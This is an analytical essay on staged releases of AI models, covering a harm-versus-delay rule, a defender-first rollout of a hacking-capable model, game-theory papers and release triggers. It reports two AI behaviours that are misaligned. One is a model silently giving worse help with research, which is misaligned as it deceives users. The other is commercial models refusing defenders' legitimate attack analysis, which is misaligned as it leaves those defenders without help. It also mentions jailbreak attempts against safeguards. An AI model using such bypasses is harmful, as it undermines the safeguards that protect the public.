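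To find unforeseen harms, a developer needs many early users who resemble the later ones. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. The chance that a group of n users includes at least one victim is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 5% for 500 hand-picked testers and 95% for 30,000 ordinary users. Someone also has to notice the harm, and a bigger group doesn't help much with that. OpenAI's A/B trial of the flattering GPT-4o had plenty of real users, but it measured their approval rather than harm. If the harm is likely to fall on people who don't use the product, staff should review what early users make with it and take complaints from non-users.

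When a staged release is meant to give people time to prepare, the first users should be those who can reduce the harm, even if they are unlike the general public. The developer should count the protections in place rather than the number of satisfied customers. Sometimes nobody needs early access. For example, when OpenAI urged banks to stop identifying customers by voice, the banks could act on that warning without access to Voice Engine.

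Releasing a model only to defenders won't reveal much about how other users will react to it. After two months of defender-only access, Anthropic released a public Mythos-class model that gave worse help with some machine-learning research without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile" and that Anthropic quickly changed it. Security teams looking for software flaws would have had little reason to complain about that limit.

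### A rule for deciding

A developer can compare what a stage is likely to prevent with what it costs:

Stage the release if p × q × H > C

- p is the chance that the release contains a serious surprise.
- q is the chance that the stage reveals the surprise in time for the developer to act.
- H is the harm the developer then avoids.
- C is the cost of the delay, including the work of running the stage.

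H includes only harm that would have happened before the developer noticed the problem and withdrew the release anyway.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer is updating a chatbot with 500 million users. It thinks there is a 2% chance of a serious surprise, which would harm one user in 10,000 before anyone withdrew the update. It first releases the update to 1% of users for two weeks, which gives it a 60% chance of discovering the problem if there is one. A problem would otherwise harm 49,500 of the remaining users, so on average the stage protects 0.02 × 0.6 × 49,500 = 594 people. If the developer values preventing each serious harm at $50,000, that is worth $29.7 million. Waiting costs each remaining user 2 cents' worth of improvement, or $9.9 million in total, and running the stage costs another $1 million, so the stage is worth running.

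Suppose a new voice-cloning tool has only 10,000 users. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance of a serious surprise, in which users would harm 2,000 outsiders. By admitting 500 users first, it could still protect 1,900 of those outsiders. Waiting costs each of the other 9,500 users $100, because no other product does the same job.

| Release | Chance of surprise | People the stage could protect | Expected benefit | Cost | Stage it? |
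|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update, 500 million users | 2% | 49,500 | $29.7 million | $10.9 million | Yes |
| Same update, 5 million users | 2% | 495 | $0.3 million | $1.1 million | No |
| New tool, 10,000 users | 40% | 1,900 | $22.8 million | $1.95 million | Yes |
| Same tool, once its uses are familiar | 2% | 1,900 | $1.1 million | $1.95 million | No |

Whether to stage the update depends on how many people use it, and whether to stage the tool depends on how novel it is. More users don't always strengthen the case for a stage, because the total cost of waiting grows with them too. Each person waiting for the update gains 6 cents' worth of protection and loses 2 cents' worth of improvement, for a net gain of 4 cents. The stage costs $1 million to run, so at least 25 million people have to be waiting to cover that. If waiting cost each person 7 cents, the stage wouldn't be worth running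 for any number of users.

The quality of the measurements can matter as much as either. If the developer of the large update looked only at users' ratings, q might fall from 60% to 5%. The expected benefit would then drop to about $2.5 million, less than the stage costs.

The same rule works for a stage meant to give defenders time to prepare, but two terms change. The developer already knows the harm, so p becomes the chance that it would happen without preparation. The term q becomes the chance that defenders finish preparing before attackers get the same ability elsewhere.

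### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the largest recent case of a release stage that provided extra time. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to give it only to organisations that would use it for defence.

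Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the programme on 7 April. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The flaws the model had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

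The company's written safety policy did not require any of this. According to a footnote in the model's system card, the decision did not stem from the policy, and the company rates the catastrophic risks the policy covers as low in the same card. So staff decided on the largest staged release of recent years by judging test results, without a formal trigger.

In early June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet built and knew of no other developer that had. A week later Anthropic judged its safeguards robust enough and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The release announcement attributes this to months of work on the safeguards but doesn't explain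 what changed in that week.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Fable's filters pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around the safeguards on most requests), though AISI made some progress towards one. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities after nine weeks, while defenders kept exclusive use of its full hacking abilities.

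The US government interrupted the release three days later. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, and to comply, Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government appeared to be worried about a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same and that recalling a product over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported on 1 July that global access to Fable 5 had returned. In October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with a system in which security teams can apply for three tiers of access to its hacking tools.

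### What the head start achieved

By 22 May, the defenders partnered with Anthropic had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to its update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) on about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, which means writing code that uses a flaw to break in. The gain in finding flaws was uncertain. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the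 same flaws with the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

This supports the decision to restrict the model but not necessarily the decision to share it with defenders. Attackers would have gained most from its ability to exploit flaws, which was clearly new. Defenders mainly needed to find flaws, and some could perhaps have done that about as well with an older model and $100 million of free computing. But Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

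Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared firms that had access with Chinese and Russian technology firms that didn't. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of exploited flaws did not change, but the share that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds because the firms disclosed many more flaws. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the free computing.

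Fixing flaws went much more slowly than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, often volunteers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Some delay was normal, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Garrity could count only 217 fixes after seven months. Mozilla alone had 271, so his count must leave out much of what partners fixed in their own products. It still suggests that the open-source part of the programme was short of people rather than time.

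Even a finished fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to study Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need a head start that lasts until users install the fix.

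### Two models of a defender-first release

Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when giving defenders a model first is worth the delay. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what attackers can do in the meantime.

#### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with three players. A laboratory first decides how many weeks to withhold a new model from attackers. An attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker can also find a flaw by working backwards from a shipped patch.

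Each step has some chance of succeeding in any given week, and a better model raises that chance. If the chance is k, the step takes 1/k weeks on average. The chances that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give the following average times for a single flaw.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
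| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both attackers and defenders get the new model, both speed up, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender gets it, the patch usually comes first. The paper's central argument is that a better model hardly helps defenders unless attackers lack it.

In the full game, giving the defender Mythos Preview before the attacker lowered the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. The best exclusive period was 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the game's probabilities at random, because they were uncertain about them. For each of four successive pairs of models, some exclusive period was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials.

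These figures depend on some strong assumptions. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chances while playing the parts of five security experts, and the penalty for delay is also assumed. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best period falls from 24 weeks to 12, so the 168 days should not be taken literally. Most importantly, the attacker in the game has only the older model until the laboratory releases the new one, because no rival company releases an equivalent and nobody steals the weights.

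#### Who Does Withholding Delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that last assumption. Skilled attackers can steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign equivalent, while a volunteer who maintains a small software project may have none of these options. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model delays defenders more.

Early access gives selected defenders a real head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If each happens at a constant average rate, the probability is:

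P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is how many times a year a defender would finish on average, λ is the equivalent rate for attackers finding a substitute, and τ is the length of the exclusive period in years. If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and attackers take three months (λ = 4), a year of exclusive access has an 11% chance of success, and a longer period barely helps. In Commey's main example, defenders take about five months (μ = 2.5) and attackers a little over a year (λ = 0.95). The chance of success is then about 32% for a nine-week period like the one before Fable 5, and about 72% for a period of 1.72 years.

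Commey then compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions about harms, benefits and speeds. The policies differ in whether the developer ever publishes the model's weights.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards at once | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders access first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep access under the developer's control | 18.3% |
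| Publish the weights with few restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% under a wider range of assumptions and fell to 7.7% under a narrower one. The conditions that favored each option are more useful than the totals. Controlled access did best when many casual users would misuse the model and skilled attackers had trouble finding a substitute. Publishing did better when many independent defenders could make good use of the model.

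Neither paper can settle whether Anthropic chose the right length for its restriction, but together they identify two things to measure, which are how fast attackers get an equivalent model and how fast defenders install protection. Commey suggests ending an exclusive period when milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems. Anthropic ended the general restriction when it judged its own safeguards ready. That makes sense for a release with safeguards but would not be enough for a release of the weights.

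### Arguments over the trigger

One reason to stage a new release is that developers have no past use to replay and so are more likely to be surprised, which raises p in the rule above. But in the graded cases novelty was a poor guide to which harms developers foresaw, and people can easily dispute what counts as new. For example, Anthropic could have called Mythos Preview an upgrade, since it took over from Opus 4.6 and, like other Claude models, produced only text.

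Measured capability is easier to defend as a trigger, because staff can test for a dangerous skill before anyone outside the company has the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on this basis. But such a trigger catches only dangers that somebody has a test for, and tests become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored so high on many of the tests first used to compare them that the results hid a large difference between the models. A capability trigger would also have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o. Commey adds that two equally capable models can need different releases if attackers already have a substitute for one of them.

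Others would stage a release when its permissions or its users change. Developers can easily check this without predicting anything. This trigger would have applied to Grok's edit button but not to the flattery update, which went to the same people with the same permissions. The trigger works better if developers count everyone a change will reach, including existing users. Almost any change to ChatGPT would then qualify, which leads to the idea of staging every launch.

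If every launch is staged, a company can't escape the rule by describing a change as small. OpenAI moved partway towards staging every launch after the flattery episode. The main objection is that a long stage also delays updates that fix problems, such as the October 2025 update to GPT-5. Staff may also stop paying attention to a check that almost never finds anything. Short, automatic stages avoid most of these drawbacks. In the worked example, if automation cut the cost of running the stage from $1 million to $50,000, the stage would pay for itself with 1.25 million people waiting instead of 25 million.

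For a large hosted service, a short automatic stage at every launch seems the best default, as long as it measures harm as well as user satisfaction. Novelty and measured danger are reasons to make that stage longer. A longer stage for defenders makes sense only when the developer can name the harm and the people who could prevent it.

Supporters of open release would skip the stages and watch what happens after release. Their best argument is that nobody can know in advance which defenders will need a model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack. Commey reports that the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code, so the staff used GLM 5.2, an open model, which they ran on their own machines. If a hostile government already has an equivalent model, restricting release may also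 hinder defenders more than it hinders that government.

The weakness of this position is that watching for harm helps only if somebody can act on what they see. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, but Stability AI couldn't recall Stable Diffusion. Some supporters of open models are having doubts. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) responds to "Black October", a month in which a run of critical software flaws came to light. Lambert describes it as the moment when AI's hacking risks began to materialise, but also sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working.

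### Rivals and chosen partners

A staged release may also achieve little if a competitor releases the same thing anyway. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May, five weeks after the Mythos announcement, that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, however, found the standard GPT-5.5 well behind at exploitation, and traced some claims of parity to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. Commey cites an AISI estimate that the best open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

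A lead of a few months is still useful if defenders can act within it, so the objection is much stronger against a year-long stage than an eight-week one. It also applies mostly to stages meant to give defenders time. OpenAI can't learn from a rival's release whether its own next update will make its model flatter people, so a trial is just as informative whatever its competitors do.

The complaint that stages favour chosen partners is harder to answer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) says Glasswing limited the model to "a few major technology companies". Mosk found that the restricted release made software security less equal between countries. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, also reported about half as many flaws in the partners' code, but made up for it by reporting more in other firms' code. A laboratory has a financial reason to favour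 controlled access, since Commey points out that it earns money from the arrangement whether or not anyone becomes safer.

It makes sense to start with the biggest maintainers, because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a small firm's product. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its later partners could affect more than 100 million people. But that doesn't justify letting the seller of the model draw up the list. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this work, but it was still running the programme itself in October, when it opened its three tiers to applications.
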